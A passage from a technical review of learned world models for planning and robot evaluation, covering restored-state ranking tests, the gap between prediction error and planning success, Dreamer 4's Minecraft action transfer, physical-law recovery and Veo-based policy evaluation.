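3. For each type of interaction, such as free movement, contact or grasping, the log covers every combination of those few inputs that the new task requires.
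4. Training has found the correct rule for each part wherever the log has data, and the model can tell which type of interaction applies.

If the rules are only approximately right, the total error is at most the square root of the sum of the squared errors in each part. For example, errors of 0.03 in the agent's position and 0.04 in the block's give a total of at most 0.05. The second and third conditions are close to Uehara and Sun's result about carrying heavy boxes across wet floors. The fourth is an assumption about training, and it fails whenever the action matters if the model has learned only the expert's habits.

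Free movement is the easiest case because an action often has the same effect everywhere. Suppose an agent moves along a line, and the log contains moves in both directions from position 5 but only moves to the right from position 3. From 5, moving right leads to 6 and moving left leads to 4, a difference of two units. If the next position is the sum of one term for the current position and another for the action, the results of the two moves must also differ by two units at position 3. Moving right from 3 leads to 4, so moving left must lead to 2.

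The log supports this conclusion only because it contains both actions at position 5. Otherwise, many pairs of terms would fit the data and give different answers for moving left from 3. The conclusion also assumes that the two terms add. If there is a wall just to the left of position 3, the agent will stay where it is, and we could not have predicted this from the log. Contact with the block makes a simple sum less plausible, since moving right has a different effect when the block is in the way.

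### Trying several actions from one state

Wu and colleagues restored a simulator to logged states to collect extra training data. Researchers can also use restored states to test a model by running each candidate plan from the same state and comparing the results with the model's ranking of the plans.

*MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to plan for teams of agents. A fixed policy proposes eight joint action sequences, the model predicts the team's total reward from each, and the team takes the first step of the sequence with the highest prediction before planning again. The researchers first tested the model's rankings on recorded sequences that mostly began in different states. The model ordered 82% of pairs correctly, averaged over 29 combinations of task and dataset. They then restored the simulator to 64 states in each of five settings and executed all eight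 proposals from each state. In this test the model ordered between 58% and 74% of pairs correctly, with an average of 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Recorded sequences make an easier test because some starting states are better than others. Suppose a sequence's reward is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts. The first depends on the starting state and has a standard deviation of 3, and the second depends on the actions and has a standard deviation of 1. A model that predicts the first part exactly and ignores actions will order about 90% of pairs correctly when the sequences start in different states, but will do no better than chance when they start in the same state.

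The two tests can give very different results. On one dataset from a simulated four-legged robot controlled by four agents, the rank correlation between predicted and real rewards was 0.90 for recorded sequences but 0.22 for proposals from the same state. Using the model to choose among the eight proposals earned slightly less reward than choosing at random, although the difference could be noise. The model's choices earned more than random ones in 23 of the 30 settings, so even a weak ranking can be useful.

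*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) also used restored states to produce training data. It used 206 human demonstrations of the Push-T task and a model that received the true physical state as well as an image. The simulator started from every fourth recorded state and executed eight of the demonstrator's actions with random noise added, which produced 48,104 extra transitions.

The branches barely changed the error on held-out demonstrations (0.012 with them and 0.011 without), but under random actions, the error in the block's predicted position fell from 14.8 pixels to 7.1. Pandya then had the models rank 256 candidate plans from each of 1,911 states. With the branches, the correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.49 to 0.80, and in closed-loop tests the share of the target covered by the block rose from 44% to 78%. The branches added new states as well as new actions, so the experiment does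 not isolate the benefit of comparing actions from the same state.

Planning with the better model still did not clearly beat imitation. The planner and a policy that copied the demonstrators both covered 78% of the target. The planner completed the task more often than that policy (33% against 23%), but no more often than a carefully tuned version of the policy. The model also greatly overestimated the progress that the planner's chosen plans would make, predicting 10.9 pixels on average where the simulator produced 1.2, which is a sign of model exploitation.

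For these tests to be fair, the simulator must restore everything that affects the future, including speeds and other details that an image may not show. Zou and colleagues checked this by rerunning the same sequence and confirming that the reward was identical. They left out their StarCraft tasks because the available interface does not allow such resets. If outcomes are random, researchers must also run each action several times and compare averages. Physical robots rarely allow exact resets or repeated runs from the same state, and Pandya notes that branching is not a way to collect data on hardware.

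### Prediction error and planning success

The Avoid-T results show that a model's prediction error can be a poor guide to its usefulness for planning. A predicted image can be accurate in nearly every pixel and still show a small agent in the wrong place. Compared with Push-T, one-step error was 14% higher for DINO-WM and 59% higher for SMWM, yet DINO-WM's success rate fell from 74% to 11% while SMWM's stayed at 85%. DriftWorld's error was 29% lower, but its success rate fell from 43% to zero.

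*AD-WM* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple reason for the mismatch. If each step changes the representation only slightly, a model that always predicts no change will have a small error. But it will predict the same endpoint for every plan, so the planner can't choose between them.

One experiment compared five versions of LeWM on a cube-moving task. A residual model predicts the change in the representation instead of the next representation itself. Action recovery trains a second network to infer the action from the current representation and the predicted next one. The comparison included a basic and a normalised form of action recovery, as well as AD-WM, which combines both forms with residual prediction.

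They also executed 300 candidate plans from each of 64 simulator states. The planner keeps the 30 plans with the best predicted outcomes and searches around them, so the researchers measured how much worse the best of those 30 was than the best of all 300. They expressed this gap, called elite regret, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst plans. The success rates are for difficult starting positions where the gripper is not touching the cube.

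| Version | One-step error (× 1,000) | Rank correlation over all 300 plans | Elite regret | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 2.72 | 0.460 | 0.074 | 3.7% |
| Residual | 3.61 | 0.469 | 0.046 | 34.7% |
| Residual, basic recovery | 3.43 | 0.470 | 0.043 | 37.1% |
| Residual, normalised recovery | 4.20 | 0.454 | 0.029 | 54.7% |
| AD-WM | 4.27 | 0.448 | 0.029 | 52.0% |

LeWM had the lowest prediction error and by far the lowest success rate. The versions' errors aren't directly comparable, because each version measures error in its own representation, and one that mostly describes the unchanging background is easier to predict without being more useful. The rank correlation over all 300 plans did not track success either, because it also depends on the order of bad plans that the planner will discard. Elite regret tracked success much better, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across 15 trained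 models, but those models came from only five designs on a single task.

### Failures in the scoring rule

A planner can also fail because its scoring rule ranks the wrong plan highest, even when the model's predictions are right. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, separated this cause from prediction error by executing candidate plans and scoring the image each one actually produced. The scoring rule was the usual one, which ranks plans by how close the representation of the endpoint is to the goal's. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best plan and 1 means doing no better than choosing at random.

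In a maze, replacing the model's predictions with the real outcomes reduced regret from 0.61 to 0.06, so prediction errors caused most of the regret. On Push-T, regret fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. Even a perfect world model would have helped little, because similar representations did not reliably mean that the block was close to its target. In Pandya's version of Push-T, the score used physical positions and distances instead of representations. Calculating it from the simulator's outcomes rather than the model's predictions raised coverage of the target by 12.2 percentage points. The benefit of a better model therefore depends on the score as well as the task.

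Good planning results can also hide a poor ranking of candidate plans. One of Zhang and Li's models reached the goal in 91% of maze episodes with a large search and frequent replanning. When they executed the final candidates from a single round of planning, the top-scored plan succeeded 76% of the time and a randomly chosen one 77%. The score had guided the search towards good plans, but it was no longer useful for choosing the best of the final candidates.

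A planner can also fail because it scores only the end of each plan. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Vesessook and Yang studied planners that predict many steps but execute only the first few before replanning. Suppose a robot is four steps from its goal, and its planner scores each plan by where the robot ends up after ten steps. Waiting for six steps and then walking for four gets the same score as walking immediately and then waiting. If the robot executes five steps before replanning, it could choose to wait every time and never arrive.

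Performance on Push-T and TwoRoom recovered when the planner scored each plan at the last step the robot would execute. This change did not solve navigation tasks in which moving closer to the goal can lead the wrong way. On those tasks, the best method based on a single score had a 26.5% success rate, and giving the planner intermediate waypoints raised the rate to between 79% and 93%. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) similarly reports that a model guides planning well only when the target lies near the end of the imagined sequence, and that nearby subgoals from an expert help most.

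This timing problem can't explain the *AnyGoal* failures in the same way, because the *AnyGoal* planner executes all 25 steps that it scores. A misleading distance measure could still explain some of those failures, especially where an image-based model failed but its true-state counterpart succeeded.

### Training models to distinguish actions

Most of AD-WM's improvement came from predicting changes and from the normalised form of action recovery. The gains varied between tasks. On Push-T, AD-WM had a success rate of 92%, below LeWM's 94%. On a physical robot arm, the same changes to another model raised the number of successful pick-and-place trials from 19 to 32 out of 45. The researchers supplied the intermediate goal images by hand and did not randomise the order in which they tested the two models.

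Action recovery can fail when the expert's action in the log is always the same function of the state, because the second network can then work out the action from the current state alone. The prediction doesn't need to contain any information about the action in that case, so this training signal can't replace exploration noise. Making an action recoverable also doesn't guarantee that its predicted effect is correct. SMWM, which uses a related method, kept its success rate on Avoid-T but fell from 85% to 32% on Stack-T, below LeWM's 46%.

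Other methods directly supply information about alternative actions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, study tasks where different actions can lead to similar-looking images but different hidden outcomes. For example, a push may or may not move an object that is out of sight. They train the model to give such futures different representations, which raised success from 65% to 75% on a pushing task with hidden objects. In their simulations, the training labels came from the hidden state, so the improvement relied on information that an ordinary camera log would not contain.

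*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly adds new trajectories to the data and retrains the model on them to address the unfamiliar states that a planner reaches while searching. The choice of action matters more when each new trial takes a lot of time or money. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses videos without action labels to propose plausible future states. An inverse model estimates which action would lead to each state, and the world model predicts the result of that action. The robot then tries the action for which the proposed and predicted states differ most.

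Across nine simulated tasks, this method needed about half as much data as existing methods and improved the resulting policies by more than 22%. It can find gaps that several similar world models would all miss, because the proposed states come from a much wider range of videos. The robot executes only one action at each step, so the method doesn't need a resettable environment but doesn't show what the other actions would have done from the same state.

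## Dreamer 4 and the parts of Minecraft it saw without actions

Video is plentiful, but most of it comes without a record of the actions behind it. If a world model could learn what actions do from a small labelled log and apply it to places seen only in unlabelled video, it could make useful predictions well beyond the log. The strongest evidence that large models can do this comes from Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that plays Minecraft. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave its world model video from three regions of the game but the players' actions from only one. The model still predicted the effects of actions in the other two regions fairly well.

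### Learning to play inside the model

The data come from OpenAI, which paid people to play Minecraft and recorded 2,541 hours of video along with their keyboard and mouse actions. One network compresses each frame. A second network predicts the next compressed frame from up to 9.6 seconds of earlier play and the latest action. When a video has no action labels, the second network receives a learned placeholder instead, so from that video it can only learn what usually happens next, averaged over what players do.

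Hafner and colleagues first train the world model to predict the video. They then add a policy that imitates the players on 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and an output that predicts whether the agent has completed a task. Finally, they train the policy entirely inside the world model. Each run starts from a recorded moment, and the model generates what follows from the policy's actions. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to better results than expected.

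During this last stage, a penalty keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and a frozen copy of the imitating policy. For example, if there are only two actions and the new policy chooses each half the time, the divergence is about 1.6 when the imitating policy chooses one of them 1% of the time, and about 6.2 when it chooses that action one time in a million. The effect resembles that of pessimism, as with the learned prior in MuZero's search.

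In the imitation stage, the model could also learn to predict success too often, because half the data consists of sequences in which players completed a task. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues trained video prediction only on the other half, a uniform sample of play.

### Actions for the Overworld only

Most play takes place in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. The Nether is an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow blocks and black towers. For the transfer experiment, Hafner and colleagues sorted five-minute recordings by whether the player had handled an item from the Nether or the End. They left out long free-play recordings, in which players might have carried such items back to the Overworld. They trained the model on video of all three regions but gave it actions only for the Overworld.

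In the test, the model received 16 seconds of held-out video from the Nether or the End, then generated the next 16 frames (0.8 seconds at 20 frames a second) using the player's real actions. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and structural similarity (SSIM) measure how closely these frames match the recording. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, PSNR equals 10·log₁₀(1/error) decibels, where error is the mean squared error across pixels, so an error of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and 0.001 gives 30. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in the two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical.

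Hafner and colleagues report both measures on a scale where 0% matches a model trained without actions and 100% matches one trained with all of them. For example, if those two models had PSNRs of 20 and 24, a result of 76% would mean a PSNR of about 23. The table also includes an experiment in which the model was trained with actions for only part of the full dataset.

| Actions supplied | Tested on | Share of PSNR gain | Share of SSIM gain |
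|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 hours | Unused play | 53% | 75% |
| First 100 hours | Unused play | 85% | 100% |
| Overworld only | Nether and End | 76% | 80% |

The 100 hours are 4% of the data, and they cover fewer players and worlds than a random sample would. Both results suggest that a model can learn what the controls do from a small labelled log, and most of what the game looks like from unlabelled video.

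### What the unlabelled video supplied

The training data included video of players acting in the Nether and the End. Hafner and colleagues withheld only the record of which keys the players pressed there. In an earlier experiment, they trained a model without any video of the Nether, and it predicted poorly from Nether starting frames. The transfer result therefore applies to places the model had seen without action labels, and is not evidence about places absent from the data.

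The training data still cannot establish what the mouse does in the Nether, because the Nether video has no action labels. If moving the mouse left turned the view right in the Nether but nowhere else, players who adjusted to this would produce the same Nether video as before. The labelled Overworld play would also be unchanged, so the data would be identical for both versions of the game. The model's predictions in the Nether therefore rest on an assumption, built into its shared parameters, that controls work the same way everywhere.

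That assumption is correct in Minecraft for walking and looking around, but it fails for some actions. A player can sleep in a bed in the Overworld, but the bed explodes if they try this in the Nether or the End. Unlabelled video of these explosions could help the model predict them. If no player had tried to sleep there, the only evidence about using a bed would come from the Overworld and would be misleading.

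The scores also give little weight to actions like this, because placing a block changes only a few pixels while turning the view changes nearly all of them. If a turn affects 80% of the frame and a new block affects 2%, by the same amount per pixel, then missing the turn adds 40 times as much squared error as missing the block. A model could achieve much of the measured gain by predicting only how the view moves, so the percentages are weak evidence that mining, building and fighting transferred too.

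### Actions that no player chose

Confounding can affect the transfer test because it used actions that players chose in the recorded situations, as at the junction where only the operator could see the corridor. For example, a player might hear a monster, turn round and swing a sword. The model receives no sound, but it can learn that a monster often comes into view when a player turns while swinging. It may then wrongly predict a monster when a planner chooses those actions, since turning and swinging doesn't make one appear.

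A robot model shows how much the choice of test actions can matter. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a video model that predicted the results of recorded robot actions with less pixel error than four earlier models. They then altered the final position of the robot's hand in 160 test cases. Human judges found implausible interactions in 48% of the resulting videos, such as an object rising after the gripper had missed it. Further training with a reward for plausible videos reduced this to 6%. A test on recorded actions would hardly have revealed the improvement, because PSNR (which rises as pixel error falls) increased only from 22.7 to 23.1 on those actions. However, the judges could not compare the videos with real outcomes, so they would have missed a prediction that was plausible but wrong.

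A simulator can provide those outcomes, as it did in the tests that ran several plans from one restored state. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) does this for driving by replaying a simulated traffic scene and changing only the test car's action. A similar test in Minecraft would copy a saved Nether world and try actions that players had not chosen there.

Hafner and colleagues tested freely chosen actions separately, by having a person play inside a model trained with all the action labels. The player attempted 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat, and completed 14. In the large version of Oasis, the best earlier model they tested, the player completed 5. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often added large structures the player had not built, perhaps because it predicted what players usually build instead of what each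 key press did.

This is good evidence that Dreamer 4's model responds to new sequences of familiar actions. However, the test measured only whether the player could complete each task in the model, and did not repeat the same key presses in the real game. The model also has a short memory, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed without cause. A planner could exploit such an error, for example if the model turned a stone into a diamond.

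### Diamonds in the real game

Playing the real game can expose such errors. Hafner and colleagues ran the trained policy for 60 minutes in each of 1,000 new, randomly generated worlds, starting with no items. Getting a diamond takes many steps, and experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The table compares the policy before and after it practised inside the model.

| Item obtained | Imitation only | After practice in the model |
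|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The 0.7% is seven episodes. If both policies were equally likely to find diamonds, the chance that all seven successes would go to the second policy would be 1 in 128. The result for iron pickaxes is much firmer, since the rise of 12 percentage points is more than six times its standard error. The second policy also made its pickaxe sooner, after 13 minutes on average instead of 17. Both policies used the same pretrained world model, so the gain came from practising inside it. The model's predictions must have been accurate enough in the situations that mattered for this practice to help in the real game.

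The real-game result doesn't show that a policy could learn to act in a region whose action labels were missing, although the transfer test might suggest that it could. Diamonds occur in the Overworld, and the policy's world model had action labels for the whole dataset. The policy also stayed near human play, and Hafner and colleagues gave it an ordered list of 25 subtasks, so it did not have to discover the route to a diamond.

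Practice inside a model does not always carry over this well. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy in a learned model of a battle game with two teams of five heroes. With the first set-up, the policy won none of its real games. Longer simulated games and a different reward raised its win rate to 34%. The rate reached 70% after Kieto repeatedly retrained the model on the policy's latest real games and penalised the policy for departing from its version that had won most often. All these wins came from one side of the map, the side that wins every game when the opposing program plays against itself.

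Kieto's first model predicted about the right number of tower falls on games like those in its original data, but 1.79 times too many on the final policy's games. When Kieto trained without the penalty, the policy's real win rate repeatedly collapsed, and no measurement inside the model reflected the decline. Dreamer 4's dynamics model has about 2,400 times as many parameters and may make fewer such errors. Even so, without the real-game episodes, a policy's success inside its own model would be weak evidence that it can succeed in the real game.

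### Action codes learned from video

Hafner and colleagues conclude that world models can get most of their knowledge from unlabelled video, but this may depend on how closely the video resembles the labelled data. *DreamDojo* (2026) pretrains a robot model on videos of people, and learning only to predict the next frames helped only marginally. The unlabelled Minecraft videos were much closer to the labelled data, because they showed the same game with the same controls.

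*DreamDojo* did much better with latent actions. A network infers a short code for what changed between successive frames, and this code replaces the missing action label. With these codes, the robot model came much closer to one pretrained with true action labels. *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (2025) also reduced the need for labels, training policies that performed well in simulated control tasks with about a tenth of the usual labelled data.

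A code learned in one setting may not have the same meaning in another. Jiang and Gu (2026) explain in *Olaf-World* that these codes often mix the action with details of the scene. They train the codes to match changes in the features of a fixed video network. They can then adapt their model to new controls with about one minute of labelled data.

*OneLA* (2026) learns one set of codes from 1.79 million clips of games, navigation, driving and robots. Small networks then translate key presses or steering commands into these codes. *OneLA* tests transfer by applying the motion from one video to a different scene and then transferring it back. The rotation error after the round trip was 25% lower than with Olaf-World's codes. However, errors can cancel on a round trip, for example if the view turns half as far as it should in the first transfer and twice as far in the second.

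*OneLA* also distinguishes commands from movements. Pressing "forward" at a wall produces no movement, so a code inferred from the video describes standing still. A planner chooses commands, and the model has to predict the resulting movement from the scene.

None of these methods provides data on the outcomes of actions that nobody took. *World Action Planner* (2026) uses a pretrained video generator, but its developers still added random noise to demonstrated actions and replayed the noisy versions, so that the training data would include the kinds of actions its planner tries.

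### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model that had learned the rules governing its environment could apply them far from its training data, but accurate prediction does not guarantee that a model has learned those rules. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' next positions in new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variance.

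They then tested whether the network would use Newton's laws when learning something new. They made 100 small datasets, each based on a simple function of a planet's mass, position and velocity, and retrained a copy of the network on each. A network that relied on these quantities should extend each function in a similar way for planets in similar states. But the retrained copies often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

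In another test, they retrained the network to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that matched its output. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended only on a cosine of a cosine of one mass. The same search found the correct law when the predictions came from a model that received the true masses and positions.

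One possible objection is that a planet's orbit does not fully determine the force on it. A light planet follows the same orbit whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two true force values from each test orbit. They also repeated the experiment with two bodies of similar mass, both of which move visibly, and the results were still poor.

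They found a related pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict moves nearly always chose legal ones, but when retrained to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong. The incorrect board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one, so it was enough for predicting legal moves, but not for a new task such as counting pieces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) argue that the orbit result came partly from design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 symbols, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring values. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to past positions during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

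With only two past positions, a simple readout of the network's internal activity explained 99.9% of the variance in gravitational force. For a short time step h, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + h² × acceleration,

so the network needs the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force. With 100 past positions, the readout found the force less accurately but recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly. This version also predicted orbits better, because averaging over many positions reduces the effect of noise.

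The reply shows that the training set-up can determine whether a network represents forces. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They suggest that the force-based network would do better far outside its data, but they did not test this. Vafa and colleagues' retraining tests don't settle that question either, because they don't include predicting where a planet would go after a push.

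In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) give an example in which even a perfect learner would need such an experiment. An object can follow exactly the same circle under gravity, which weakens with distance, and under a spring-like force, which strengthens with distance, so no recording of the circle can distinguish the two. But if someone releases the object from rest at twice the radius, its initial acceleration is eight times as large under the spring-like force as under gravity. This ambiguity does not explain Vafa and colleagues' result, because the solar systems in their data had orbits of many sizes and shapes, which rule out the spring-like force.

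### A lamp in an earthquake

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) provides better evidence that video models can learn a reusable law, because Li, Wang and colleagues changed the input and checked the response against the correct equation. They adapted six pretrained video models to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. Training used 5,206 simulated videos and no physical equations. The lamp does not affect the earthquake, so the shaking avoids the confounding that players' choices can cause.

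They then halved, replaced or stopped the shaking partway through 24 new cases, which gave 63 altered versions. The Wan model predicted the resulting change with an error less than half the size of the true change in 60 of the 63 versions. Four other models met this threshold in between 53 and 63 versions, and the sixth met it in 27.

A harder test used wide swings. A real pendulum takes about 7% longer to complete a 60-degree swing than a 10-degree one. This effect is nearly absent from the training data, where the nonlinear part of the motion accounts for only 0.74% of the squared displacement. Five of the six models still reproduced it after seeing two seconds of swinging. When the models received only a single image of the lamp held at an angle, only Wan reproduced it, in three of four runs. The Hunyuan model left the lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees, although its average error on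 ordinary test videos was the second lowest. It produced the right motion when it had seen the lamp move, so its failure came from misjudging the starting state.

Pretraining on other video seems to have been important. Li and colleagues also trained two models without a pretrained video generator. On familiar kinds of video, their error was about half of Wan's, but they could not keep the lamp's shape when it started at a steep angle, and they merged three hanging objects into one. The pretrained models' earlier training data may have included many swinging objects, so these scenes may not have been new to them, even though they were new relative to the 5,206 videos.

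Brief contact was harder to predict than steady swinging. When Li and colleagues trained Wan on a block that rocks and hits the floor, the model predicted at most 31% of the real loss of speed at each impact. Giving the model true past frames reduced its overall error but did not correct its predictions of the impacts.

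## Robot policies evaluated inside a video model

Robot developers would most like to use video models for tasks full of contact, such as grasping and placing objects, but contact is hard for current models to predict. Testing a policy on hardware is slow because someone has to reset the scene after every trial. If a policy succeeded about as often in generated video as on a real robot, developers could compare many versions of it without using hardware. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* and checked the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials.

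### Eight seconds of generated video

The researchers further trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings. The resulting model takes the current camera images and a sequence of future arm positions, and generates the images that follow. The robot has two arms and four cameras. The model generates all four views together, since one camera may show something that is hidden from another.

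A simulated trial has five steps:

1. The policy receives real images of the starting scene and a written instruction.
2. It chooses up to a second of arm movements.
3. Veo generates the video that would follow from those movements.
4. The policy receives the generated images and chooses its next movements, and the loop continues until the video is eight seconds long.
5. A person watches the video and marks the trial as a success or a failure.

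The eight policies were versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, which Google trained on a year of demonstrations by human operators. The researchers tested them on 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. Running every policy once on each combination takes 640 real trials, each with a simulated counterpart that starts from the same images.

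Veo ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but had a strong linear correlation with them.

### What a good ranking supports

Choromanski and colleagues measured errors in ranking with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If R_i is the real success rate of policy i, and n is the number of policies, then

MMRV = (1/n) · Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · w_ij,

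where w_ij is 1 if the model puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each policy therefore contributes the real gap between it and the most different policy that the model misorders it with. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the model predicts 40%, 20% and 30%. It has swapped the last two, which differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. Swapping the top two instead would give 0.13, because they differ by 20 points.

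This measure uses only the order of the predicted rates. The study's other measure, the Pearson correlation, also does not depend on their overall level. If a model predicted exactly half the real success rate for every policy, the correlation would be 1 and the MMRV would be 0. A developer could use such a model to choose the best policy, but not to decide whether that policy is reliable enough to sell.

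A correlation estimated from only eight policies is also imprecise. If the observed value is 0.9, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.98. That calculation treats the policies as a random sample, but they were all versions of one system, so the correlation may not hold for a policy with a different design.

The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose a model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation will be about 0.89. If the developer is choosing between similar policies, whose rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, it will be only about 0.45. Similar policies are also hard to tell apart in real trials, since a success rate of 50% measured on 80 trials has a standard error of 5.6 points.

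Eight seconds is long enough to pick up an object but not to do most household jobs, and errors accumulate in longer videos. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared generated and real robot videos over 40 seconds. For one general-purpose video model, the PSNR fell from 14.4 decibels in the first eight seconds to 10.1 in the last eight. A smaller model that kept a memory of the first frame and of earlier motion did better, with its PSNR falling from 19.8 to 17.4.

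They also found that some common measures of video quality are misleading. Among entries to a public competition, models with steadier backgrounds tended to be worse at predicting the outcomes of policies. A model can keep the background perfectly steady by ignoring the robot's actions and generating a still picture.

### Altered scenes, rebuilt on a real table

To test less familiar situations, Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to alter the overhead photograph of a scene, then used another version of Veo to generate the other three camera views to match. They made four kinds of change: a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, such as a teacup or a kitchen brush. They then rebuilt the altered scenes as closely as they could with real objects and ran five of the policies in both the simulated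 and real scenes.

For the policy that had done best in the ordinary scenes, Veo predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least, the cloth more, and the new objects the most. The real trials largely matched this prediction. Across the kinds of alteration, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. If each kind counts as one data point, swapping the ranks of two kinds whose real success rates differ by 12 percentage points would produce that MMRV.

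With only four points, though, the correlation would be 0.86 or higher 7% of the time even if predicted and real rates were unrelated and normally distributed. The comparisons between policies add some support, since Veo's predictions correlated strongly with the real rates within each kind of alteration, especially for the cloths and toys. All the policies did badly with new objects, which left little difference between them to predict.

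The videos also suggested why the policies failed with new objects. When asked to put a pink brush in a bowl, the best policy reached for a banana instead. A developer could respond by collecting more demonstrations with unfamiliar objects.

Rebuilding the scenes provides much stronger evidence than generated video alone, but only for the cloths, toys and objects tested. Confidence about other changes depends on how similar they are to these. The objects were new to the policies, but Veo's general training videos probably included many toys and brushes. A cloth or toy also mainly changes what the policy sees and has little effect on how other objects respond to touch. The results therefore support a prediction about a yellow cloth better than one about a greasy cup, which may look like a clean one but slip from the gripper.

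### Why other models predict too much success

Veo's predicted success rates were too low, but Ma and colleagues found that the video models entered in a competition often overestimated how well policies would do on real robots. Their own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real rates, although they say that video models' tendency to show failed contact as successful still needs work.

The likely cause is that robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Suppose a log contains 1,000 grasps and only 20 of them miss. A model trained on this log has little chance to learn what a miss looks like. If it always shows the object rising with the gripper, it will be wrong on just 2% of held-out grasps, but it will also predict success on every grasp by a new policy that misses 40% of the time. Xu and colleagues found the same tendency to predict success after adapting a video model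 with successful demonstrations alone.

One remedy is to record more failures. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model suggests tasks based on what is on the table, and a robot policy attempts them, often clumsily. The system can run for up to eight hours without supervision. The researchers compared models trained on six hours of this play with models trained on six hours of human demonstrations. Training on play instead of demonstrations reduced a standard measure of visual error from 0.080 to 0.066 on missed grasps, which appear less often in demonstrations, but only from 0.084 to 0.082 on successful grasps.

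Yin and colleagues then evaluated 18 policies, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials of each. Success rates in the model trained on 30 hours of play had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones, with a usual 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.95. Models trained on human demonstrations did worse, and their most common mistake was to show a success where the real robot failed. A model trained on recordings of people controlling the robot to play freely with the objects did worst, possibly because those movements were unlike the ones the policies made. Varied data helps most when it includes the kinds of mistakes that policies make.

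False successes can also harm a policy that trains inside the model. Yin and colleagues raised a weak policy's real success rates by up to 65% by training it in the play-trained model. When they used the model trained on demonstrations instead, the policy learned behaviors that the model wrongly predicted would succeed, and its real success rate fell.

### An error that correlation hardly shows

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, added failures from a simulator to their training data and measured the effect on the success rates of three policies at four real tasks. The correlation barely changed, rising from 0.93 to 0.95, but the line that best fitted the results moved noticeably. If x is the real success rate in percent, the predicted rate changed from

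0.76x + 18.4 to 0.82x + 10.5.

The fitted prediction fell from 26% to 19% for a policy with an actual success rate of 10%, but only from 87% to 84% for one with an actual success rate of 90%.

Success bias would produce this pattern. Suppose a model turns a fixed share h of real failures into successes and a fixed share f of real successes into failures. As a percentage, the predicted rate is then

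100h + (1 − h − f)x.

The formula gives a straight line, so the correlation would be perfect apart from random variation, however large h is. Fitting it to the two lines gives an h of 18% before the extra training data and 11% after it, while f rises from about 6% to 7%. Policies that often fail benefit most from false successes, so the bias makes bad policies look closer to good ones. The shares may not be fixed, but the calculation shows why developers should look at the fitted line as well as the correlation.

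The simulator recordings that supplied the failures came to 71 hours, about 1% of the training data. Other researchers try to do without recorded failures. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) alter the actions in successful demonstrations and reward the model for videos that follow the altered actions and look physically plausible. Li and colleagues trained DreamTrue in a similar way. Neither method shows the model the real outcome of an altered action.

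To check whether DreamTrue's videos show the correct outcomes, Li and colleagues ran four policies in a conventional simulator for 240 episodes, of which 144 failed. They gave the recorded actions to DreamTrue and to Ctrl-World, an earlier robot video model, and people judged whether each generated video showed a success. Ctrl-World showed 26 of the 144 failures as successes, and DreamTrue showed 12.

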